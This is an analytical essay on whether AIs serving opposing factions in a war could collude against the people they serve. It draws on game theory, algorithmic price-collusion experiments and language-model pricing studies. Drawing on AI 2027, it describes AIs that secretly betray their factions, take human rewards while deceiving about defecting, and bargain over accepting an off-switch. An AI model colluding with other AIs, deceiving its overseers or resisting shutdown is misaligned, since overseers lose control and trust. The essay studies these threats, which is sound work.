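The standard pricing market gives a rough idea of how that cost depends on the punishment. If one cut from the monopoly price led to competition forever, a customer would have to pay the seller a bonus of about 2.10 to make that cut, or a little over six rounds of monopoly profit. If the other seller punished the cut for only one round, a bonus of about 0.035 would be enough, or roughly a tenth of one round's monopoly profit.

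Q-learning agents learn relatively mild punishments. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, agents that cut their price lost 3 to 4 percent of their discounted profits, so a bonus slightly larger than that loss would have made the cut worthwhile. These amounts don't carry over to a war, but the comparison suggests that a small inducement could break a front with mild punishments.

A payment to an AI would raise two further problems. The faction would have to convince the AI that it would still pay once it no longer needed the AI's help. The AI would have to convince the faction that it had really left the front, since it could take the reward and secretly keep working with the others. The AI Futures Project considers the second problem a serious weakness for the human side, because people cannot get credible commitments from systems far more intelligent than they are.

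The reward might also have to be enormous. An AI that expects a quarter of the universe from its agreement with other AIs will not give that up for computing time or legal protection. Such an offer seems more likely to work early, while AIs still need humans and expect to gain less from each other.

In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, the Americans have built a loyal system called Safer-4. China's DeepCent-2 secretly tells Safer-4 that it cares nothing for China and would betray the Chinese for little in return, and asks what it can get. DeepCent-2 is offering to betray its own faction rather than other AIs, but an AI willing to do that might also betray its fellow AIs if humans offered more.

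### Where the two views part

The AI Futures Project, Gatlen and Drexler do not cite the pricing experiments in these works, so using the experiments to judge between the two views is an inference that depends on four points.

The first difference is how often the agents meet and how much is at stake. Pricing agents meet many thousands of times over small sums, and a seller that cuts its price can lose more in later rounds than it gains from the cut. The AIs in the scenarios bargain a few times at most, over nearly everything. With so much at stake, an AI might break any agreement that left it a chance to win outright, a danger that also appears in theories of why wars start.

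The second is how much the agents differ. Drexler expects different histories and opposed goals to hinder collusion. Kokotajlo and colleagues think AIs with different goals would still make a deal, as long as each preferred it to fighting.

The third is communication. The AIs in both scenarios negotiate secretly and in detail, whereas most of the pricing agents could only watch each other's prices. Drexler would restrict communication between systems. Gatlen would still have doubts even if the AIs could talk freely, because nobody could check whether they would keep their promises.

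The last is whose interests the agents pursue. A pricing agent that keeps its price high earns more for the firm it serves. Agent-5, Deep-2 and DeepCent-2 betray the people they are supposed to serve, but Elara-3 does not. If real systems mostly resembled Elara-3, they might still make deals across enemy lines, but only to protect their own factions. AIs would unite against both factions only if they were willing to act against the people they serve.

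## How many rounds, how visible the moves, how large the prize

In the standard pricing market, a seller that undercuts its rival gains a little for one round, then faces the same rival again. In a war, one round of help that an AI gives for little in return might settle which faction survives, and so which AI still has anyone to bargain with. Economists have worked out what happens to collusion when the future is short, when sellers cannot see each other's moves, and when one round is worth much more than the rest. Political scientists have studied the related question of why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. These theories are about firms and states, so applying them to AIs is an inference.

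### One customer each

The table compares the pricing market of Calvano and colleagues with the simplest faction case, in which two warring factions each have one capable AI.

| Pricing market | Faction case | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|
| A seller sets a price | An AI sets terms for its help | Mostly, though terms can have many parts |
| Both sellers serve the same buyers | Each AI serves one faction | No |
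| A price cut takes customers from the rival | A better offer strengthens the AI's own faction | No |
| Sellers punish a cut by charging less for a time | An AI responds by helping its own faction cheaply | Partly, because the response also affects the war |
| The game goes on whatever the sellers do | An undercut can end it | No |
| Every round is worth about the same | One battle can outweigh all the others | No |
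| Each seller sees its rival's last price | Factions may keep their terms secret | Only if the terms leak |

The biggest difference between these AIs and competing shops is their customers. A shop that lowers its prices immediately takes sales from the shop next door, but an AI that asks less of its own faction takes nothing from the other AI, because the enemy faction would never deal with it. Each AI is a monopolist toward its own side, and in peacetime it would have no reason to ask for less. The AIs are rivals only because of the war, since a faction that gives up less for its AI's help is more likely to win, and a defeated faction has nothing left to give.

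Collusion would presumably be harder if a faction could choose among several AI systems, because the systems would have to avoid undercutting others on their own side as well as those on the opposing side.

Q-learning agents also take hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, while a war might allow a few dozen negotiations. This difference matters less for agents that can reason about the game before they play it. Bichler and colleagues defend the use of simple markets in these experiments by arguing that collusion found there may well occur in more complex settings too. By complex settings they mean markets where supply and demand fluctuate, not games that one player can end. They also cite a 2022 study by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which collusion broke down when reinforcement-learning agents moved from their training environment to the market itself.

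### A game that one undercut can end

A small model with invented payoffs illustrates how the possibility of victory changes the incentive to hold out. In each round, each AI either holds out or helps its faction for little in return. Each cell lists AI 1's payoff first, then AI 2's.

| | AI 2 holds out | AI 2 helps cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| AI 1 holds out | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| AI 1 helps cheaply | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

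An AI that undercuts alone gets 5 because its faction suddenly has an advantage and gives it far more work and computing power than it would at the higher terms. The other AI gets 0 because its faction is retreating and has nothing to spare.

If only one AI undercuts, its faction wins the war with probability w. From then on that AI gets W in every round and the other gets nothing. With probability 1 − w the war goes on, the other AI stops holding out, and both get 1 per round forever, as under grim trigger. If both hold out or both undercut, the war continues.

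An AI that holds out forever gets 3 / (1 − δ). An AI that undercuts gets 5 now and, from the next round on, an average of wW + (1 − w) per round. Multiplying both values by (1 − δ), as in the threshold formula for the pricing market, shows that holding out lasts if

**3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ[wW + (1 − w)]**

If an undercut can never decide the war, w is 0 and the condition is δ ≥ 0.5, much as in an ordinary market.

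Now suppose δ is 0.9 and W is 5, so that a victorious faction keeps treating its AI generously. An AI that keeps holding out can expect 27 from later rounds. An AI that undercuts gains 2 immediately, then 45 from later rounds if its faction wins or 9 if the war continues. Undercutting is better when those later gains average more than 25, which happens once w exceeds about 0.44.

If W is 0, the victor discards its AI. The gamble is then worth 0 after a victory and 9 otherwise, so undercutting is never worthwhile, and a higher w makes undercutting worse. Such an AI is useful to its faction only while the faction has an enemy, so it has no reason to help defeat that enemy.

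| W, the payoff per round after victory | Holding out fails once w exceeds (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|
| 0 | never |
| 2 | never |
| 3 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.04 |

If the prize, W, is below about 2.78, an AI would have no incentive to undercut, even if it were certain to win. If the prize is very large, a small chance of winning is enough incentive.

Patience also works differently here than in a pricing market, where sufficiently patient sellers can always sustain high prices. With a W of 5 and a w of 0.5, an undercutter gains an extra 2 in the round when it undercuts, then can expect an average of 3 per round, the same as if it had held out. No discount factor below 1 would therefore deter it.

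The payoff of 5 for a lone undercutter is the least certain number in the model, because an AI that asks less of its only customer might receive less. But even if it gets 2, so that undercutting immediately lowers its payoff, holding out still fails when w exceeds about 0.53. Most of the temptation to undercut therefore comes from the prize for victory rather than from the extra payoff in the round when it undercuts.

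This suggests that a faction facing a common front should try to raise W by promising its AI a good position after the war, though the promise raises W only as far as the AI believes it. Suppose the faction promises 5 per round, and the AI thinks it will get this with probability b and otherwise get nothing. W is then 5b. For the AI to gain by undercutting, b would have to exceed 0.56 even if an undercut were certain to win the war, and 0.79 if it had a 60 percent chance of winning. A victorious faction no longer needs the AI's help, so an AI might well not trust the promise that much. But an AI that wants its faction to win would count the victory itself as part of W, whatever happened to the AI afterwards.

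### Wars with a known last round

Collusion between sellers breaks down when everyone knows which round is the last, and a common front between AIs would too. Suppose both AIs know that an armistice will take effect after round 10 and that no undercut can decide the war before then. In round 10, helping for little in return yields 5 instead of 3 if the other AI holds out, and 1 instead of 0 if it does not. Both AIs will therefore undercut in round 10 whatever happened earlier, which removes the reason to hold out in round 9. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the AIs never hold out.

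The argument requires an end date that everyone knows for certain, which wars rarely have. An uncertain end only makes the AIs less patient. If an AI gives the next round a weight of 0.95, and the war has a probability e of ending by itself after each round, the AI's effective discount factor is 0.95 × (1 − e). Leaving aside undercuts that decide the war, this stays above the threshold of 0.5 until e reaches about 47 percent. AIs might therefore still hold out together in a war that could end any month.

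AIs can reward and punish each other through the terms they offer factions only while the factions need their help and they need something from the factions. The last round therefore comes before the end of the war if one faction is due to finish a replacement for its AI on a known date, or if an AI expects to soon be strong enough to take what it wants.

The experiments do not show how capable language models would behave in a war with a fixed end date. Q-learning agents competed when they cared little about the future. Telling language-model agents to prefer earlier profit barely changed their prices, but no agent in these tests had a known last round to reason back from. With a known last round, language models might undercut from the start or, as people often do when there are many rounds, cooperate anyway.

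### Undercutting that nobody can see for certain

Firms can punish a rival for undercutting them only if they notice it. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed that firms could in principle police a cartel even when demand is uncertain. In their model, firms choose how much to produce and see the resulting market price, but not each other's output. A low price might mean that someone has produced too much, or just that demand was weak. The firms keep output low while the price stays above a set level. When the price falls below it, they start a price war by producing more for a while, then return to low output.

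These price wars happen even if nobody has cheated. If firms ignored a low price whenever weak demand could explain it, any of them could cheat without being punished. They therefore have to start price wars even when weak demand alone has lowered the price, and the cartel earns less than it would if every firm's output were visible.

In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (2021), Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, who also built the standard pricing market, tested whether Q-learning agents could learn something similar. Two sellers with no production costs each choose an output between 70 and 105. The price is a demand level, either 290 or 310 with equal probability, minus their total output. Under competition, each seller produces 100 and earns 10,000 on average, while in a cartel each would produce 75 and earn 11,250.

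Suppose both sellers produce 75 units. The price is then 160 when demand is strong and 140 when it is weak. If one seller raises its output to 95 when demand is strong, it earns 13,300 instead of 12,000, and the price falls to 140. An agent that sees only the price cannot tell whether the other seller raised its output or demand was weak.

The agents also had the handicap of remembering only the last price. Green and Porter's firms know how long a price war has lasted, so they can stop it on time. An agent with a one-round memory that produced a lot whenever the last price was low would keep the price low and never stop. The trained agents could end a price war without tracking its length because they adjusted their output in proportion to the last price. The lower the price, the more they produced, but not so much that it fell again. The price recovered a little, so they produced less in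 the next round, and after several rounds they were back at their usual output.

The researchers then compared profit gains with and without a view of the rival's output:

| What each agent sees | Δ, fixed demand | Δ, small demand shocks | Δ, larger demand shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's last output | 84% | 80% | 84% |
| Only the last price | 90% | 76% | 72% |

Hiding the rival's output increased collusion when demand was fixed, raising Δ by about five points. Calzolari and colleagues suggest that the agents could explore more thoroughly because they had a smaller table to fill, and that their simpler strategies may have been easier to coordinate. Hiding output reduced Δ only when demand was also random. Excluding the effect of random demand itself, the researchers put the reduction at about 9 points with small shocks and 17 with larger ones. The second figure is less certain because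 agents in the larger-shock runs could choose from 27 outputs, while the fixed-demand figures come from agents with 15.

They also forced one agent to raise its output after training, as in the 2020 experiment. The other agent responded by raising its own output, and did so more strongly when demand was weak than when it was strong. This is evidence of punishment, but the paper doesn't report how much the agent that expanded lost. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's objection, that a cleverer plan might exploit such agents, could apply here too.

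When the researchers paired trained agents with new partners, Δ fell from 75 to about 40 percent, then rose back above 60 percent within a few thousand rounds. The same test in the pricing market had cut Δ from 85 to about 20 percent. Δ therefore fell less for agents that observed less about each other, perhaps because their simpler strategies were more alike.

An AI in a war would probably be in a similar position to these agents. It would see what happened on the battlefield but not the terms the enemy's AI had accepted. A sudden defeat might mean that the other AI had begun to help for less in return, or that the enemy had better generals or better weather. If the AI never responded to defeats, the other AI could secretly undercut it, but if it did respond, it would sometimes help its own faction for less after a defeat caused by bad luck.

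Such a mistake costs sellers some profit for a few rounds, but in a war it could let one faction win, and neither AI could undo that by returning to its old terms. Keeping terms secret should therefore weaken collusion among AIs in a war more than it did among these sellers. Secrecy alone would probably not be enough to end the collusion, since the sellers kept most of their profit gain even with the larger shocks.

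The payoff model shows roughly how visibility and the prize interact. Let d be the probability that the other AI recognises an undercut that has not ended the war. An AI that misses the undercut keeps holding out. The table assumes that W is 5 and that no AI mistakes bad luck for an undercut.

| w, the chance that an undercut decides the war | Lowest δ at which holding out lasts if every undercut is recognised | Lowest d at which it lasts if δ = 0.9 |
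|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | none below 1 | none |

If individual rounds hardly matter, the AIs can fail to detect eight in nine undercuts and still keep colluding, but they can miss only about one in seven if an undercut has a 40 percent chance of deciding the war.

### When one round matters more than the others

*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984) examines what colluding sellers do when demand is unusually high and everyone can see that it is. Suppose N sellers offer identical products and each earns Π in the current round. A seller that charges slightly less than the others takes the whole market and earns about N × Π, a gain of (N − 1) × Π, but loses K, the value of all future collusion. The gain rises with current demand. K depends on average future demand,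 so it does not change with current demand if each round's demand is independent of the last.

Suppose there are two sellers and K is 30. In an ordinary round, each earns 10 at the monopoly price and could gain another 10 by undercutting, but would then lose 30 from the punishment. In a boom, each could earn 40 at the monopoly price, and undercutting would bring another 40, which is more than the punishment would take away. The sellers can prevent this by lowering their price until each earns only 30. Once demand is high enough to make undercutting the monopoly price profitable, any further rise in demand makes the price fall.

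Rotemberg and Saloner also describe a simpler version in which sellers can choose only the monopoly price or the competitive price. When demand is high, the sellers know the monopoly price will not hold, so they all charge the competitive price for that round. They return to the monopoly price when demand drops.

Rotemberg and Saloner cite American railways in the 1880s and the car industry in the 1950s, which had price wars when demand was high, and cement, whose price tended to fall when the economy grew. Broader evidence is mixed. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of US manufacturing, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions, though its results on profit margins in high-margin industries fit Rotemberg and Saloner's prediction.

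A decisive battle is the counterpart of a boom. In the payoff model, one round with w above 0.44 is enough to break the front, even if w is zero in every other round. Sellers protect their collusion during a boom by lowering their price, which reduces what an undercutter can gain. The AIs could not protect the front this way, because the prize for winning the war stays the same however little they ask for in that round. Even if both AIs worked for nothing in the decisive round, so that an undercutter gained nothing immediately, the front would still fail if w exceeded 0.5.

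The AIs would have to make an undercut less decisive, for instance by giving both factions so much help before the battle that a little more would not change the outcome. They might also drop the front for that battle and resume it afterwards, as sellers do in the two-price version. If both AIs expected this, neither would treat it as a betrayal, and both would keep their customers unless the battle ended the war.

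The two theories predict that collusion weakens at different times. In Green and Porter's model, firms start price wars after bad results they cannot explain. In Rotemberg and Saloner's, sellers compete harder when they can all see that the stakes are high. AIs that maintain a united front could be vulnerable both after an unexplained defeat and before a battle that everyone expects to be decisive.

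### Bargains that fail although both sides would gain

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) starts from the fact that war is costly. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and each can go to war at a cost of $20 with an even chance of winning everything. War is then worth $30 to each, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than $30. Fearon shows that such a division always exists if the states can split what they are fighting over, do not enjoy gambling and recognise that there is one true probability of victory. An explanation of war therefore has to show why they fail to agree on one.

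The same reasoning supports those who expect rival AIs to make a deal. If both AIs would lose something by fighting, some division of the gains would leave both better off than a fight.

It also suggests that AIs holding out together could make peace between the factions more likely. If the AIs' terms add $10 to each side's cost of war, the value of war to each falls from $30 to $20, and the range of settlements both sides would accept widens from $30–$70 to $20–$80. By holding out successfully, the AIs might help end the war that made them valuable, so an AI that would lose its position in peacetime would have a reason to ask for less, or to keep the war going in some other way.

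Fearon finds two convincing reasons why bargains fail. One is that each side has private information about its strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it. If both states in the example were sure of victory, each would demand at least $80, and no division of $100 could satisfy both. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not use its better information to get a settlement, because the Russians had no reason to believe claims about the quality of its army, and revealing how it planned to win would have made winning harder. AIs trying to agree on a common front could have the same problem, since each would want to exaggerate what it could do for its faction and hide whatever it might need if the agreement broke down.

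The other reason is that the sides cannot commit to a bargain. Fearon's example is two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. Repeating the game does not help, however much they care about the future, because a dead man cannot retaliate. The same is true in the payoff model when W is 5 and w is 0.5 or more.

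An advantage to striking first can have this effect between states. In the $100 example, if a state that strikes first wins 75 percent of the time, a first strike is worth $55 to either state, and no division of $100 gives both of them $55. Fearon doubts, however, that this has often been enough to cause a war. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of stable bargains and so make other problems harder to solve. By analogy, a fairly high w might make a front of AIs fragile but not impossible.

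Suspicion is one of those other problems, because an AI that holds out while the other undercuts gets nothing that round and may lose everything. In the payoff model, with δ at 0.9 and W at 5, holding out stops being worthwhile once the chance that the other AI will undercut this round reaches 94 percent if w is 0, 76 percent if w is 0.2, and 26 percent if w is 0.4. So a moderate doubt could end a front in a war, while almost no doubt would end it in an ordinary market, even though both AIs would still prefer to keep it.

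*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two causes of war to states racing to build superhuman AI, and considers commitment problems the greater danger. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies them to a conflict between AIs and humanity. He expects the two sides to disagree about who would win, because nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of victory from its benchmark scores and no such war has happened before. Many people might also assume that AIs will always be docile, and so see no need to bargain with them.

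Goldstein expects commitment to be difficult because AIs keep improving, sometimes in sudden jumps. Humans would have little reason to trust a bargain that an AI could renegotiate once it became much stronger. Some concessions would also shift the balance of power on which the bargain rests. An AI would become weaker if it accepted an off-switch and stronger if humans let it improve itself.

He adds that enemies limit their wars by relying on obvious lines that both recognise, such as borders, the distinction between soldiers and civilians, or the non-use of nuclear weapons. Like tit-for-tat, these lines work best when each side can answer a violation in kind. An AI may have no cities or civilians, so humans might have nothing comparable to spare or to threaten.

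Goldstein does not discuss AIs that serve rival factions, but his argument bears on them. Two such AIs would resemble each other more than either resembles its human faction, because both would depend on data centres, both could copy themselves, and each could respond in kind to the other's moves. Some of the obstacles he describes would therefore hinder an agreement between a faction and its AI more than one between the two AIs. If so, it might be easier for the AIs to hold out together than for a faction to promise its AI a future after victory.

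Shifts in power could make collusion between the AIs harder to sustain, though. If one faction is about to train a much stronger version of its system, the other faction's AI can expect to lose its share of any deal the two AIs have made. It would then have a reason to undercut the other AI while it could still affect the outcome, much as a declining state may start a preventive war. Collusion would be most stable between AIs that were equally strong and expected to remain so, which is unlikely during an arms race.

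To keep AIs from uniting against humanity, Goldstein suggests giving them legal and political rights within existing states, so that they identify with those states. In the payoff model this would raise W, because an AI with a secure place in its own country has something to gain from that country's victory. He also suggests building AIs on a wide range of architectures, so that they think differently and find it harder to coordinate.

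## Whether agents built on different models still keep prices high

Most experiments so far have matched Q-learning agents against each other or language models against copies of themselves. Warring factions would more likely rely on AIs from different developers, with different aims and information. These differences could make it harder for the AIs to predict each other, and so harder to keep their terms high. They could also make high terms easier to keep, if one system set them and the others followed.

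Researchers have reached different conclusions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, find that most differences between agents weaken collusion. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, finds that mixing models has no reliable effect on average and the result depends on which models share the market. Lee also notes that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who tested a written ban on collusion, found about as much collusion between models from different developers as between identical models.

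### Differences in patience and information

Keppo and colleagues start with a model of two sellers that follow grim trigger and choose each round between a high price and the competitive price. If the sellers see each other's prices, each needs a discount factor δ of at least (U − H) / (U − C), the usual threshold, where U, H and C are the profits from undercutting, the high price and competition. One seller too impatient to meet this threshold is enough to end the collusion. The threshold rises with the price, so a pair too impatient to sustain the monopoly price may still sustain a lower one.

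The sellers can also differ in how well they observe each other. Let ρ be the probability that a seller's rival notices a price cut. A cut that the rival misses brings no punishment, so the expected loss in later rounds shrinks to ρ(H − C), and the condition becomes

**δ ≥ (U − H) / [U − H + ρ(H − C)]**

When one seller is badly informed, its rival is the more tempted to undercut, because it runs little risk of being caught. With the standard market's figures for the best undercut, the rival's threshold is 0.39 if the other seller notices every cut, 0.56 if it notices half and 0.87 if it notices a tenth. A rival with a δ of 0.95 would still be deterred if the other seller noticed only one cut in thirty. In theory, then, poor information should matter little to very patient sellers unless they miss almost every cut.

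### Pairs of unlike agents

Keppo and colleagues tested these predictions in the standard market with agents built on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Each agent's prompt stated the discount factor to use, 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for a myopic one. The researchers ran each pairing ten times. A run ended once the two prices stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

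| Pair of agents | Average price | Above the competitive price | Rounds until the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.801 | 22% | 195 |
| Both myopic | 1.472 | 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.619 | 10% | 141 |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.576 | 7% | 151 |
| 32-billion and 14-billion-parameter models | 1.775 | 21% | 458 |
| Language model and Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 1.583 | 8% | 1,000 (never settled) |
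| Language model and Q-learning agent that has stopped learning | 1.506 | 2% | 1,000 (never settled) |

A myopic partner more than halved the price rise, but the model predicts a fall all the way to the competitive price. One explanation is that a patient seller can raise prices by itself. If its rival always chooses the price that earns the most in the current round, and the patient seller knows this, the market's profit formula implies that the patient seller does best by charging about 1.64, and the rival responds with about 1.55. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent averaged 1.65 and the myopic one 1.60. Most of the 10 percent rise can therefore occur without any threat of punishment.

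Both agents gain from this arrangement, but the follower gains about five times as much as the leader. When the leader charges 1.64 and the follower charges 1.55, the leader earns 0.237 per round and the follower earns 0.297. Under competition, each would earn 0.223.

In the pair with unequal information, the agent that could not see its rival's prices charged a steady 1.60. The other tried higher prices, got no response, and settled at 1.55, where it took more of the customers. Keppo and colleagues interpret this as evidence that unequal information disrupts collusion. But they did not test a pair in which neither agent saw the other's prices, so the missing information may have lowered prices by itself.

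*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that limiting the information agents see can lower prices even when the agents are identical. The researchers ran pairs of agents with the same Gemini model and set-up in the standard market. Prices were near the monopoly level when the agents saw a round-by-round record of the last 100 rounds, including the rival's prices. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the price position (0 for competitive, 1 for monopoly), and so did replacing the record with a summary. There were only five runs per set-up, and the results varied widely.

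The results for pairs with Q-learning agents are harder to interpret. For pairs that never settled, Keppo and colleagues report the lower of the two prices in the last round, which makes these pairs look more competitive than an average of the two would. A thousand rounds is also very short for Q-learning, since Calvano and colleagues' trained agents may have needed tens of thousands of rounds to adapt to new partners.

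Pairing different kinds of algorithms does not always prevent high prices. In one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, a language-model agent competed against a simple rule that raises its price one step after a sale and lowers it one step otherwise. The agent began matching the rule's price in round 3, and by round 21 both had reached the highest price buyers would pay. Against four common learning algorithms, another version of the agent undercut its competitors and took 71 to 72 percent of the total profit. So how predictable the other seller is may matter more than whether it is the same kind of program.

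The difference in model size barely affected prices, though prices took more than twice as long to settle. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the larger model held its price fairly steady and the smaller one gradually learned to follow. The larger model then dropped its price to 1.75 while the smaller stayed near 1.80. At those prices, the larger model earns about 0.343 per round, slightly more than its share of the profit at the monopoly price, and the smaller earns 0.300.

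Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient agents, keeping them all the same kind. This weakened collusion, but less than the published percentages suggest. Three agents charged an average of 2.00 and four averaged 1.63, while five never settled on a price and ended near 1.51. The paper compares all these prices with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers join, to 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Measured against those figures, four agents charged 23 percent above the competitive price rather than 11 percent, and five charged 15 percent above it rather than 3 percent.

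A smaller check with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs per pairing, gave a similar ranking of prices but at much higher levels. Two patient agents charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price of 1.925. The price fell to 2.00 when one agent was myopic and to 2.09 when only one saw its rival's prices. These lower prices were probably more profitable for the sellers because they were closer to the monopoly price. If both sellers charged the average price, Δ would be 0.14 for the two patient agents, 0.96 for the pair with unequal patience and 0.83 for the pair with unequal information.

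GPT-5-mini also reacted strongly to an instruction to avoid collusion. Prices fell to about 1.04, barely above cost, in every pairing except the one with unequal information, where they settled at 1.44. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' quantity-setting market, a written ban did not reduce collusion by the same model, so the effect of such an instruction seems to depend on the market or the wording.

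### Four developers' models in one market

Lee studied differences between models more directly. He used a four-seller version of the standard market, with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. Each seller has a strong incentive to undercut, because dropping its price to 1.50 while the other three charge the monopoly price raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34.

The sellers used the cheapest models from four developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model), with reasoning set to the minimum. All were told to maximise long-run profit, saw the last 20 rounds and kept short notes. Lee tested four uniform markets, in which every seller used the same model, six markets with two sellers on each of two models, and one with a seller on each model. Lee ran each one 20 times for 200 rounds, and the results below are averages over the last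 50 rounds. For each mixed market, the uniform-market columns average the results its models had in their own uniform markets. The price averages in those columns are calculated from Lee's figures.

| Models in the market | Average price | Price in uniform markets | Δ | Δ in uniform markets | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini only | 2.29 | – | 0.72 | – | 19 |
| Claude only | 1.91 | – | 0.79 | – | 19 |
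| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | – | 0.24 | – | 14 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | – | −0.15 | – | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 2.10 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 1.90 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 1.71 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 2.46 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | 2.27 | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 | 2.07 | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 |
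| All four | 1.41 | 2.08 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 |

The uniform markets already differ greatly. Claude and Gemini agents earned about three-quarters of the possible gain, while DeepSeek agents often undercut each other until prices were near the competitive level. The GPT agents earned low profits, but in 14 of 20 runs this was because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many buyers left, not because they competed.

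Mixed markets had an average Δ of 0.31 and uniform markets 0.40, a gap that chance could easily produce. Profits were higher than the average of the matching uniform markets when Gemini was combined with Claude or DeepSeek, and lower when Claude was combined with DeepSeek or GPT. On Lee's main test, none of these effects remains significant after correction for the seven mixtures tested. The best-supported result is for the market with all four models, where half the runs ended near the competitive price.

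GPT agents also kept prices from settling, because they kept making small moves toward their rivals' prices and the other agents reacted. Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT agents, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without them.

### Who raises the price and who profits

Gemini agents opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude agents at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices in these markets then fell, mostly in the first 30 rounds. After that, Gemini and Claude agents rarely changed their prices, even when a rival had just undercut them. Gemini agents lowered their price in the round after a new undercut 22 percent of the time, and Claude agents 18 percent. Prices therefore stayed roughly where they were when the agents stopped reacting, and they were highest for Gemini agents.

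These prices meet the broad definition of algorithmic collusion but probably not the strict one, since an agent that undercuts slightly can expect to go unpunished most of the time. Lee did not force any price cuts, so we don't know how these agents would respond to a large one.

The agents that charged slightly less than the leader earned the most. When Gemini shared a market with DeepSeek, the Gemini agents charged an average of 1.85 and had a Δ of 0.59, while the DeepSeek agents charged 1.79 and had a Δ of 0.87. DeepSeek agents had a Δ of only 0.24 when they competed among themselves. Across all six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT. Lee reports the same order for the market with all four models, but Claude's Δ there (0.16) was slightly higher than DeepSeek's (0.12). He connects this pattern with an older economic theory of price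 leadership, in which a leader keeps the price high and loses sales to followers that charge a little less.

The profit formula shows roughly how much the price leaders lose by charging more than the others. If two sellers charge a steady 1.85 and two charge 1.79, the first pair has a Δ of about 0.71 and the second 0.97. If the first pair matched 1.79 and nobody reacted, all four would have a Δ of about 0.81, so the leaders give up about 0.10 by staying at 1.85. That is small compared with the 0.71 they would lose if matching set off a round of undercutting that ended in competition.

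The model alone does not determine which agent earns more. In Fish and colleagues' mixed market, both agents used GPT-4, and the one given the text about undercutting earned more. Bichler and colleagues used the same Gemini model for both sellers and varied how it received information and chose prices. Competition was harsher in their market because the products were identical and the cheaper seller took every customer. The product cost 0.10 to make, and no buyer would pay more than 0.36.

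In one run, the first agent saw a round-by-round record of recent prices and set one price per round. The second saw a summary of past rounds and the rival's last prices, and it chose the probabilities with which its price was drawn at random each round. In the last 100 rounds, the first agent always charged 0.36. The second charged the same price in two-thirds of those rounds and one step less in the rest, when it took all the customers. Together they earned 98 percent of the monopoly profit, and the second agent got 66 percent of their combined profit.

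When the second agent could not see the first one's prices, the market price averaged only 0.26, but the second agent still took 71 percent of the profit. The roles reversed in other pairings. The agent with the round-by-round record, playing against one that set a single price from a summary, earned 14 percent of the profit when both could see each other's prices and 75 percent when only it could see the other's. Each result comes from a single run, so together they show that roles can change but not how often.

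An agent that leads by setting high prices may also stop doing so. Bichler and colleagues paired the language-model agent with an algorithm that used the agent's observed price to calculate what it would have earned at every other price. The algorithm stayed one or two steps below the agent's high prices and took 71 percent of the profit over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds the agent gave up its high price, and both prices fell to about 0.19.

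### Why the conclusions differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different baselines. Keppo and colleagues compare every mixed pair with two patient agents, the most collusive of their uniform two-seller pairs. Lee compares a mixed market with the average of the uniform markets it combines. By Lee's standard, unequal patience itself had almost no effect, because the mixed pair's price of 1.619 is close to 1.637, the midpoint between the prices for two patient agents and two myopic ones. A myopic agent lowers prices, but its difference from its partner does not seem to reduce collusion further.

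The studies also differ in that Keppo and colleagues report prices, while Lee mainly measures profit. In Lee's data, no mixed market had a higher average price than its uniform counterparts, even where profits rose. Uniform Gemini markets charged more than the most profitable price, partly because four of the 20 runs stayed at the opening price of 3.00. Mixing in Claude agents brought the average to 2.08, close to the monopoly price. Without the four stuck runs, the uniform Gemini price would be about 2.11, and Gemini's mixtures with Claude and DeepSeek would be priced slightly above the midpoints between the models' uniform prices instead of below. Even then, mixing would mostly have averaged the models' prices.

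Agents that were impatient or could not see their rivals' prices charged lower prices, as theory predicts. Agents built on different models but with the same goal and information often kept prices high, though a market with four different models came close to competitive prices. Neither study combined these conditions, so nobody knows how two different models would behave if one were also less patient and worse informed.

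### Unequal AIs on opposing sides

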